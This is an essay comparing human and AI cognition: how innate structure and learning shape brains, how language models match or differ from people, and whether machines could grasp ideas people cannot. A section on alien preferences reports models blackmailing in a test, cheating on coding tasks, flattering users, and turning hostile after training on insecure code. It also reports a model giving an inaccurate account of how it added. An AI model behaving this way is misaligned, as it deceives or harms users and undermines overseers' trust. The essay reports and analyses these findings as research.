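*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared brain scans of 475 infants, mostly about two weeks old, with scans of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. The scans showed which regions rise and fall in activity together while a person rests. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas is more closely tied to activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement than to activity in prefrontal areas involved in language and planning. In blind adults, the reverse is true. The infants' primary visual area fell between the two patterns, but their secondary visual areas were more like those of blind adults. This suggests that the sighted pattern in those areas develops after birth, rather than being present at birth and disturbed by blindness.

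So seeing seems to produce part of what looks like the brain's normal design. But the infants did resemble sighted adults in the balance of connections within and between the two halves of the brain, and a published review of Tian and colleagues' paper stresses that how closely infants resemble sighted adults depends on which networks one compares. Also, regions that are active together do not necessarily do the same work.

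Evidence from children who gain their sight late is also mixed. Makin and Krakauer cite children who were born with cataracts and had them surgically removed, some as late as age 12. The children could see something at once and fell for the same optical illusions as everyone else, so no other function had completely taken over their visual cortex. But *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* notes that such patients usually keep severe visual impairments, and that each week of delay before surgery makes their vision somewhat less sharp. The visual system apparently has much of its layout from the start but needs experience to work well. This doesn't fit very well with either the view that the mind is a collection of finished programs or the view that the cortex is uniform and any part of it can learn anything.

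### What fits in a genome

There is also an argument from arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. At only one bit each, a record of their strengths would take 12.5 terabytes:

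100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 16,700

The genome is therefore more than 16,000 times too small to store even one bit for every synapse. A wiring plan would need still more space, because it would also have to specify which cells each synapse connects. Picking one cell out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, which raises the shortfall to a factor of about 600,000. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system.

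This rules out a genome that specifies each synapse individually, but a rule such as "cells of this type connect to cells of that type nearby" takes few bits and can place billions of synapses. Cannell himself makes this point about the primary visual cortex. It has some 200 million cells, but he sees no reason to think that its starting design is more complicated than that of a much smaller region, since growth can repeat one pattern many times.

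By the same reasoning, the genome has plenty of room for innate mechanisms. If only 1% of it, 7.5 megabytes, is available for them, and each takes a kilobyte to describe, there is room for 7,500 mechanisms, far more than evolved modularity requires. A crude face detector, two dark patches above a third, fits in a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, which is 100 bits. Cannell argues that evolution finds short solutions much more easily than long ones, and that every extra bit carries a penalty. This is a reason to expect fewer and simpler mechanisms than the space allows, but he admits that the effect is difficult to quantify.

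The ratio also doesn't measure what share of the mind is learned. The 12.5 terabytes are what the synapses could store, and a person would have to retain about 100,000 bits every second, awake and asleep, to fill them with learned information by the age of thirty. More importantly, a small amount of built-in information can have a very large effect on what is learned. Suppose a program learns chess by playing against itself and receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two signs changes one bit and leaves the learning method, the board and the rules the same, but after training the program plays to lose. Nearly everything in the trained network is learned in both cases, but what it learns depends on that one built-in bit.

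### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, takes a middle position. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system includes the cortex, the cerebellum and several structures beneath the cortex, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. In his view, it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It is full of specific innate circuits and supplies rewards, reflexes and basic drives.

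A child's liking for cake shows how the steering and learning systems might work together. When the child first tastes cake, the steering system's innate response to sugar produces a reward. The learning system then begins to pick up on what came before the reward, such as the look and smell of the cake, and later the bakery and the word "cake". The genome specifies only the response to sugar, and the learning system works out what leads to sugar in the child's particular world.

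Innate circuits can also influence what the cortex learns. If a rough detector in the brainstem turns a newborn's eyes towards faces, the cortex gets a lot of practice with faces and becomes expert at recognizing them, in roughly the same place in every child. The adult then has what looks like an evolved module for faces, though evolution supplied only the detector and the wiring. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, had a similar view. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, he thought the neocortex was a blank slate at birth and that experience programs it, probably with help from the older regions beneath.

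Byrnes's argument assumes less about the cortex than Cannell's does. He can accept that its regions differ in layout and that adults cannot reassign them, because a system can learn from scratch and still be unable to learn something else later. The infant scans do not settle whether he is right, since the connections seen at two weeks might be a starting layout or the beginning of something learned. His claim would be weakened most if the cortex had useful knowledge before any experience. Makin and Krakauer report that the map of the body is largely in place at birth, but a fetus already moves and feels, so the map may be partly learned.

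An AI could therefore learn like a person without wanting what a person wants. Engineers could build a machine that forms concepts much as we do, including a good concept of kindness, but has no drive that makes kindness rewarding. To copy human drives, they would first have to know what those drives are, and Byrnes regards the social ones as an unsolved problem. The body has receptors for sugar but none for a friend's pride, so a fixed circuit somehow has to respond to an idea that the learning system formed and stored in no predictable place.

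### Do similar methods and similar data give similar minds?

Cannell wrote in 2015 that the data is "all that matters" in the end. He inferred from this that AI would be human-like, which follows only if the machine's learning method and data are like ours and nothing else makes much difference.

The brain and artificial networks learn by methods that are alike only in outline. Cannell agrees that the brain probably does not correct its errors the way artificial networks do. His critic added that the image-recognition systems of the time needed enormous collections of labelled pictures, while people manage with far fewer examples, which suggests that people start with more built in. But the details of the method may not matter much. Cannell points out that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of visual cortex when trained on natural images. This is good evidence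 for the early stages of vision, where one way of describing edges suits the images much better than others, but it is less clear that there is one best way to describe a friendship or a proof.

People born blind grow up with very different input from sighted people, so studying them helps test the claim about data. Makin and Krakauer describe a study in which blind people heard sounds from various categories of object, and sighted people saw pictures from the same categories. Categories that produced similar activity to each other in one group's visual cortex tended to do so in the other's, which would be surprising if data were everything. The study can't distinguish between two explanations. The brain may have these categories, or a tendency towards them, from the start. Or both groups may have learned them from living among the same objects and speaking the same language. The second explanation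 would make AI more likely to resemble us, because it means that very different senses can lead to the same concepts.

Attempts to raise apes like children test the remaining assumption. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. Her cortex had the same general plan as ours and her surroundings were human, but she learned to say only about four words. That number understates what she understood, because a chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, but no ape raised by people has developed anything like a human mind. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell attributes the difference to scale. He describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with roughly ten times as much training, with about a factor of three from its larger size, another three from a longer childhood, and the rest from small adjustments. Byrnes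 would also consider drives, since a child who badly wants to imitate and please other people learns far more from the same household. On either explanation, a similar learning method and similar data were not enough to produce a human mind.

An AI does not have to be small, and its developers can give it more text than any child will hear, but neither advantage settles what drives it will have. In his 2015 essay, Cannell described the learning of values as an unsolved problem and suggested studying how people acquire theirs. He also expected a universal learner to become whatever its surroundings called for, such as a driver in a driving simulator or a game player when trained on Atari games. If he was right, developers choose how humanlike an AI becomes when they choose its training. An AI that learned mainly from simulations or from its own experiments could use a very brain-like method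 and still turn out quite unlike us.

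## How alike are people and today's AI systems in the way they think?

Large language models learn from human writing by a method that resembles the brain's only in outline, so they could easily be like us in some ways and unlike us in others. Researchers have compared models' behavior with people's, their internal representations with the brain's, and their learning with children's. Similarity in one of these respects doesn't guarantee similarity in another, since a model could give the same answer as a person after reasoning differently, or reason like a person after learning very differently.

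### Predicting what people will do

The most ambitious attempt to capture human behaviour in a language model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz's research group published in *Nature* in 2025. The group took Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million human choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data more accurately than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It still did well when the researchers changed a task's story, structure or whole subject. Its success probably comes partly from the human text that Llama had already been trained on.

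However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine A pays out more often through round 50, and machine B pays out more often after that. The person starts with A, notices the change, and switches to B for good at round 55. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. But if the rule plays in the person's place, starting with A, it repeats its own previous choice every round and never switches to B.

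Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play alone, with only its own earlier choices as history. In a slot-machine task like this one, it predicted people's choices better than the original Llama did, but when playing alone it adapted less well to the switch, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have many rounds left to use what they find, but Centaur did not. Its training had included both types of task. On a card-sorting test outside its training, it kept applying old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

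*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a different test, in which researchers deleted the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur did worse than with the real instructions but still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Much of its success must therefore come from patterns in the sequence of choices. The false order provides weaker evidence than the deletion, because Centaur's job was to predict other people's answers, and a human observer who could see that the participants were not answering "J" would also ignore the order.

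Critics also object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, when most people manage about seven. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and could in principle fit data from any source. Namazova and colleagues reply to such complaints that a simulator can be useful without the right mechanism. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. That is a fair defence of Centaur as a tool, but the digit test still matters to the question of how closely its thinking resembles people's. People rely on rules of thumb partly because they can hold so little in mind, and Centaur has learned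 to predict the resulting behaviour without having that limit.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that ordinary language models have become much more accurate than people at guessing the next word, which makes them worse models of how people read. They remember more of their training text than anyone could, and more of the words that came just before the one they are guessing.

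Language models share some human biases, though not always to the same degree. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models show this bias more strongly than people do. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an extreme example of this tendency to answer "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its written reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then answered that this was incorrect, and immediately corrected itself.

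### Comparing what networks represent

Inside a network, each input becomes a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether the same inputs get similar lists in both. For example, if one network produces similar lists for a dog and a wolf, and a very different one for a teapot, they can check whether the other network does the same. They can't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because a unit in one has no set counterpart in the other and the lists may have different lengths.

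One common method makes a table of the distances between every pair of inputs for each network, then measures how well the two tables agree. Another looks only at near neighbours. For each input *i*, it finds the *k* inputs closest to it in network A and the *k* closest in network B, and counts how many are on both lists:

score for *i* = (number of shared neighbours) ÷ *k*

The average over all inputs is 1 if the networks agree on every neighbour, and about *k* divided by the number of inputs if they are unrelated.

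In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this neighbour score to compare vision models given images with language models given the images' captions. The more capable language models agreed better with the vision models. The researchers proposed that networks of all kinds are converging on one shared statistical model of reality as they improve, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, even an AI that had never seen human text might come to represent the world much as other capable systems do, perhaps including people. Minds would then become more alike as they became more capable, at least in how they represent things.

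The agreement was modest to begin with. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on the original 1,024 image-caption pairs and got a score of 0.135 with ten neighbours. This means the two networks shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When they searched 15 million pairs instead, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so both networks match it with those. In a huge collection, the vision model can match it with cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks have similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

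Part of this collapse comes from how agreement is measured. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. However, agreement between two image networks, or between two text networks, held up in the larger collections even with few neighbours. So fine agreement is possible, but networks trained on different kinds of data do not seem to reach it.

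It is harder to establish whether agreement grows with ability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why bigger models can score as more alike without being more alike. Some measures give higher scores when networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each image went with the wrong caption, and measured how much agreement remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a standard measure of overall agreement and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed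 at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how close those things are.

Shi and colleagues dispute half of that. They show that the correction for choosing the best layer can remove a real trend. When they compared networks at fixed layers, overall agreement still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on the same measure of overall agreement, language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Some of the likeness between networks therefore comes from their shared design rather than from what they learned.

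### Predicting brain activity

Other studies, unlike those above, compare models with human brains. Researchers record someone's brain activity with a scanner or electrodes while the person reads or listens to a text, and run the same text through the model. They then fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal numbers, and test it on recordings they had set aside. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, could predict all the explainable variation in one set of recordings, and that models better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity. Many people took this as evidence that brains and language models process language in similar ways.

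In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. The earlier study had assigned moments to the fitting set and the test set at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could land in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, which makes neighbouring moments alike whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model with no information about language, only about which moments were close together, and it predicted the recordings at least as well as GPT-2 XL.

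When the researchers set aside whole passages for testing, the dummy model's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score fell too but stayed above zero, so some of the match was real. But simple features accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL could explain in every set. These included a word's position in the text, the rate at which words arrived and, in one set, a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The link between predicting words and predicting brain activity also disappeared among models that take context into account. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid these mistakes, and that studies with longer stories often do find the link.

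A larger study, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), supports the more modest reading. It used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain regions in all three languages. But the models' early and late layers did not correspond to early and late stages of processing in the brain, and representations that used the whole sentence did not consistently predict brain activity better than representations that were fixed for each word. What brains and models share may be mostly word meanings, which both could learn from the same language in different ways.

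Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used much stricter tests. To pass, a model had to beat scrambled versions of itself, reproduce the pattern of agreement between brains, lose accuracy in the right places when Jia removed a relevant feature, and match brain recordings almost as well as they match each other. None of 146 comparisons passed. The tests did detect signals that Jia had planted and, in one dataset, the similarity between repeated brain recordings. In another dataset, though, even one person's brain failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there means little.

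The brain studies also used older models. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, and Yang and colleagues relied mainly on BERT, a type of model from 2018. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT-2 XL matched the brain least well on social and emotional matters and on physical common sense, and that further training on those subjects improved the match. Models have become far better at both since then, so neither the mismatches nor the matches found in these studies may apply to today's models.

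### How a model adds 36 and 59

It is sometimes possible to look at the mechanism directly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two routes through the network that work side by side:

1. One route handles rough sizes. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a total of around 92.
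2. The other route handles only the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later layers combine the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Nothing in the trace corresponded to carrying. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded whatever internal steps led to the right number, while the model learned to explain addition from the human explanations in its training text.

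Here, familiar behavior clearly comes from an unfamiliar process, though not a wholly foreign one. People checking a restaurant bill also combine a rough total with a look at the last digit. They are also often wrong about how they reached a decision, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. The model is unusual because it normally adds by these two routes, even though it was trained on more descriptions of the school method than any child has read.

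Newer models write out long chains of reasoning. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that the number of tokens these models write on a problem predicts how long people take to solve it, and concluded that thinking takes similar effort for both. Vankov and colleagues tested this by changing how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote out. On five of six tasks, accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed the reasoning. The model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which take people longer. The researchers suggest that the model has simply learned from its training examples that harder problems come with longer solutions. Its written reasoning may still help with problems too hard to solve without it, but the match with human response times doesn't show that it reasons as people do.

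### Learning

The difference in learning is easier to see. A child hears several million words a year, so a ten-year-old has heard at most about 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words:

11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 110,000

Cannell's figure of a thousand lifetimes was much lower, mainly because he counted people's thoughts as well as the words they hear.

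The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. The child also sees, touches things, asks questions and gets answers, none of which a word count includes. The model also learns more than the child does, including law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. Since 2023 the BabyLM research competition has challenged entrants to train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best of these models handle much of English grammar. A network can therefore learn a good deal about the form of a language from about as many words as a child encounters. Learning to reason seems to take more. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews recent work and concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning to reason and at applying what they have learned to new cases.

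Some researchers see parallels in the order of learning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as training goes on, a model's representations first come to match language features found in children's brains, and later those found only in adults' brains. This would be a real similarity if it holds up under the kind of checks that Hadidi and colleagues applied. The review also describes models that were told to write like children of different ages and produced more complex language for the older ones. This is much weaker evidence, because it shows what the models know about children rather than how the models themselves learned.

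Models differ from people more sharply in how they learn after training. A person's brain keeps changing. Even the amputees whose brain maps stayed stable for years could learn a new name or a new route to work. A typical language model can learn a new notation or the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few pages of instructions, sometimes faster than a person. But because its weights are fixed, as Karpathy described, it retains what it learned only while those pages are in its input.

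Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights during use, and researchers on continual learning are trying to make that work. The main obstacle is that each weight serves many skills at once. Suppose a company trains a finished model only on its own legal documents. Each step changes the weights to predict those documents better, but nothing in the procedure protects skills that depend on the same weights, such as chemistry or French, so they can decay. Mixing old material back in helps but takes more computation. A model that learned separately from each user would also be harder to test, and developers could no longer serve everyone cheaply with copies of one set of weights. Instead, developers usually save notes for the model to read next time and train a new version periodically. This is more like a person who can't form new long-term memories keeping a very good diary than like ordinary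 human learning.

### Is there something alien underneath?

People who accept all these findings still disagree about what they imply, above all about what AI systems want. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AIs unpredictable preferences that are very unlikely to match ours. They say a model's friendliness is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. In an online appendix they list cases where, in their view, "AIs steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". These include models that blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively.

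Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people do everything on this list. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss any good behaviour as a mask, so no observation of present systems could count against their view. By the same reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution, because evolution shapes a brain only through the genome, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think this makes the outcome of training far more predictable.

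The charge of untestability is partly right, because behaviour can't test a theory that fits both friendly and unfriendly behaviour. But the Mechanize founders' alternative is also hard to test. Human writing contains blackmail, cheating, flattery and nearly every other vice, so almost anything a model does will have some human precedent. Training by reward favours whatever scores well, which explains the cheating more simply than either theory does. And human motives don't guarantee safety, as one reader of their essay pointed out, because a person with selfish aims and superhuman abilities would be dangerous too.

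Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that the assistant is one of many characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. Their best evidence is that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also begin to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, even though the code is the same. The difference makes sense if training changes what sort of character the model portrays, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes insecure code on request. Other researchers have found that an internal feature driving the harmful behaviour is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. This is roughly what we would expect from Cannell's distillation argument.

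On this view, there could still be something else behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the underlying network is an alien actor with its own aims, which could stop playing the character. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. They doubt the strongest version of the alien actor view, partly because models trained for chat mostly just continue text that falls outside the usual chat format, as models without that training would, and show no sign of hidden aims.

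One of their experiments is harder to classify. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, with heads leading to a probability puzzle and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, it gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the version from before the assistant training stayed close to even. So the preference also affected text in the user's voice. Avoiding a harmful task is an ordinary, decent aim, but a model that only simulated text should give heads and tails roughly equal probabilities.

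Marks and colleagues also say what would count against their view, and they do so more clearly than either side of the argument over the book. They expect it to hold less well if developers put far more computation into training after pretraining, or train models on work with no human counterpart, such as reading industrial sensors or running many factories at once. Developers did greatly increase that later training in 2025, but as of February 2026 Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account getting worse at predicting the models' behavior.

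## Could a machine understand something that no person ever could?

Training by reward can lead an AI system to ideas that nobody has had before. Writers disagree about whether people could then learn those ideas. A dog can't understand algebra however patiently it is taught, and some writers expect that people will be just as unable to understand a superintelligence's ideas. Others think that a mind able to learn algebra can, with enough time and help, learn anything that any mind can.

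### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made the best-known case for the second view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he holds that people can explain anything that has an explanation, and that an AI would be the same kind of explainer. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

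1. A universal computer can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. So can a person with a pencil and plenty of paper.
2. Another mind could therefore beat us at following procedures only by being faster or having more memory, and people can build tools that supply both.
3. Understanding takes more than following procedures, because somebody has to come up with explanations. People do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and Deutsch sees no limit on the explanations they can reach in this way.
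4. If another mind could understand something that we never could, even with such tools, part of the world would be inexplicable to us. Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The fourth step is doubtful by itself. No dog will ever understand the tides, even though they follow natural laws. Deutsch would answer that dogs don't create explanations, so the argument depends on the third step, that a mind that creates explanations can reach all of them.

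He uses the word "people" for any being with this ability. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that beings on other planets who create new explanations would be like us "in the most important way". Deutsch (2019) extends the word to artificial general intelligences, because understanding them would take concepts such as creativity, disobedience and morality, but he does not mean today's chatbots. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations, which he contrasts with turning prompts into output.

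A pseudonymous writer put the argument in terms of computer science in two online posts in 2022. A computer with unlimited memory can check whether the brackets in an expression match, however deeply they are nested, but a device with a fixed amount of memory can't, because deep enough nesting exceeds its memory. This is a difference in kind, and the writer thinks chimpanzees differ from people in a similar way, since a chimpanzee society would never build a rocket, however long it had. But superintelligence seems unable to achieve anything useful that human civilisation never could. On this view, machines might think faster and remember more, but no mind is of a higher kind than one that can learn any computable procedure.

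The philosopher Colin McGinn had argued the opposite in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a grasp of it. Monkeys understand things that are closed to rats, we understand things that are closed to monkeys, and McGinn saw no reason to assume that everything is open to us. His main candidate for something closed to us was the link between the brain and consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection and the brain by observation, and neither method shows us both. McGinn thought that an ordinary natural property connects the two, but that neither method can give us a concept of it. A mind built differently might grasp that property easily.

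Decades of failure to explain consciousness are poor evidence for closure, because we could have failed just as long if the problem were merely hard. The universality argument has a similar weakness. As a reader objected in a discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, if there are thoughts that people cannot have, we can't notice that they are missing. Very capable machines make the question easier to test. If a machine kept succeeding by using an idea that no expert could learn, even with the machine's help, we would have some evidence of closure even though we couldn't understand the idea ourselves.

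### What Turing's result leaves out

In 1936 Turing described a machine that can imitate any other computing machine. It needs unlimited time and tape, which no brain or computer has. Deutsch's second step allows for this by letting people use tools, but tools do not guarantee understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of a kindergarten child who learns to manipulate the symbols of logic. Since any computation reduces to such manipulations, the child could perform any computation. But he would have no idea why he was doing it, and if he forgot a rule, he couldn't work it out again.

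There is also no theorem showing that a universal learner exists, as there is for a universal computer, and one of the closest results in learning theory is negative. In the 1960s the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied programs that see a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and guess the rule behind it. He proved that no program can learn every computable rule this way. Anyone who knows how the program works can repeatedly look for a way to continue the sequence that makes it change its guess. If there is always another such continuation, the program never settles on an answer. Otherwise, it eventually keeps the same guess however the sequence continues, so it must be wrong about some of the continuations. In either case, there is a computable rule that this program never learns but some other program could.

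Gold's result means that Deutsch can't simply extend Turing's result from computing to learning. It doesn't refute Deutsch, because the sequences are contrived and a person who can't guess a rule may still understand it once somebody explains it.

Differences between people are a further problem. If universality is all or nothing, there should be a point at which it begins, yet people range smoothly from those who never master decimals to those who discover new mathematics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch about adults who can't do tasks such as reading a driver's licence. Deutsch agreed that brain damage can put a task out of someone's reach. But if 24% of the population has the difficulty, he said, it is "definitely not hardware", so the cause must be the ideas those people have acquired. That doesn't follow, because short-sightedness is also very common and comes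 from the shape of the eye.

A more cautious defence is that nearly anyone could learn linear algebra given decades, no other worries and an excellent tutor. This may be true, but nobody has tested it, and it turns a claim about what people can learn into one about how long they would need. Time also matters in Deutsch's account of history. He argues in his 2019 essay that early humans cannot have used their capacity for thought mainly to innovate, because progress would then have been rapid from the start. So even if he is right about universality, a universal mind can fail for many thousands of years to understand things it is capable of understanding.

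### A proof too long to read

Suppose a computer produces a correct proof that is 100 million lines long, and a mathematician reads one line a second for eight hours a day:

100,000,000 ÷ (8 × 3,600) ≈ 3,472 days

A mathematician who read a 300-million-line proof at one line a second, without stopping, would need about nine and a half years to finish it. Most lines of a difficult proof take far longer than a second to understand, and at a minute a line she would need 570 years. The proof may contain no step that she couldn't follow, but she would die before she had followed all of it. A machine that reads a million times faster differs from her only in degree, but that difference is enough for it to understand the proof when she can't.

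She could divide the proof among a thousand readers. At a minute a line, they would finish in about seven months, though each would know only a thousandth of it. This can still work well if the proof has parts whose results people can use without knowing the details. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups this way, over more than ten thousand pages.

She could also look for a shorter proof, but there may not be one. Suppose a formula used the length of any provable statement to give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then find out whether a statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for ordinary mathematics, so there is no such formula, and some short statements must have only enormously long proofs. Kurt Gödel pointed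 out in the same year that new axioms can sometimes shorten a proof dramatically. Even so, for any given set of axioms, some proofs will be too long for people and short enough for a faster machine.

It is less clear whether a machine would understand such a proof. Computers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer by starting from the final checkmates and working backwards. In some of these positions the winner needs more than 500 moves, and strong players can see no plan behind most of them. The computer has no plan either, only a stored result for every position, so neither people nor the computer understands why these positions are won. To understand more than we can, a machine would have to find a pattern small enough for it to use in its thinking but too large for us. The universality argument doesn't rule out such patterns.

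### What players learned from machines

Board games are a good test of what people can learn from machines, because the best programs play far better than any person and a player's improvement is easy to measure. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so none of its ideas came from human games.

In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players lacked. They compared lines of play that the program preferred with worse ones it had considered, and found patterns in its internal numbers that separated the two. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions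 of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

So people can learn at least some ideas that a machine developed without any human examples. But the study had only four players, and practice with this kind of puzzle may account for part of their improvement. The researchers also selected ideas that were teachable, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, and an average player might have learned nothing from the same examples.

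The evidence from Go covers many more people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose noticeably after AlphaGo. Professionals also began to play previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier new moves had been. Some players may simply have memorised what programs recommend, which doesn't require knowing why a move works. Still, people could evidently learn from the machine's style of play.

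Programs can also miss ideas that an amateur can learn and use, even at tasks they do far better than people. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly encircling a large group of its stones. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play.

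### Answers that nobody can explain

Mathematics is a harder test, because a new idea there can take years to learn. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026), Terence Tao warned that computers might soon confirm a proof of an important theorem even though nobody could explain the proof. Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, divided problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the textbooks. AI had already sped up the first two, but its written explanations were worse, often spending pages on trivial steps and hurrying past the new ones.

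*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Problem solving was a good proxy for a long time because people could rarely solve a famous problem without learning something new about the subject. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out which answers they need. An AI that chose its own questions might not have this difficulty, but people would then understand neither its answers nor why it had asked those questions.

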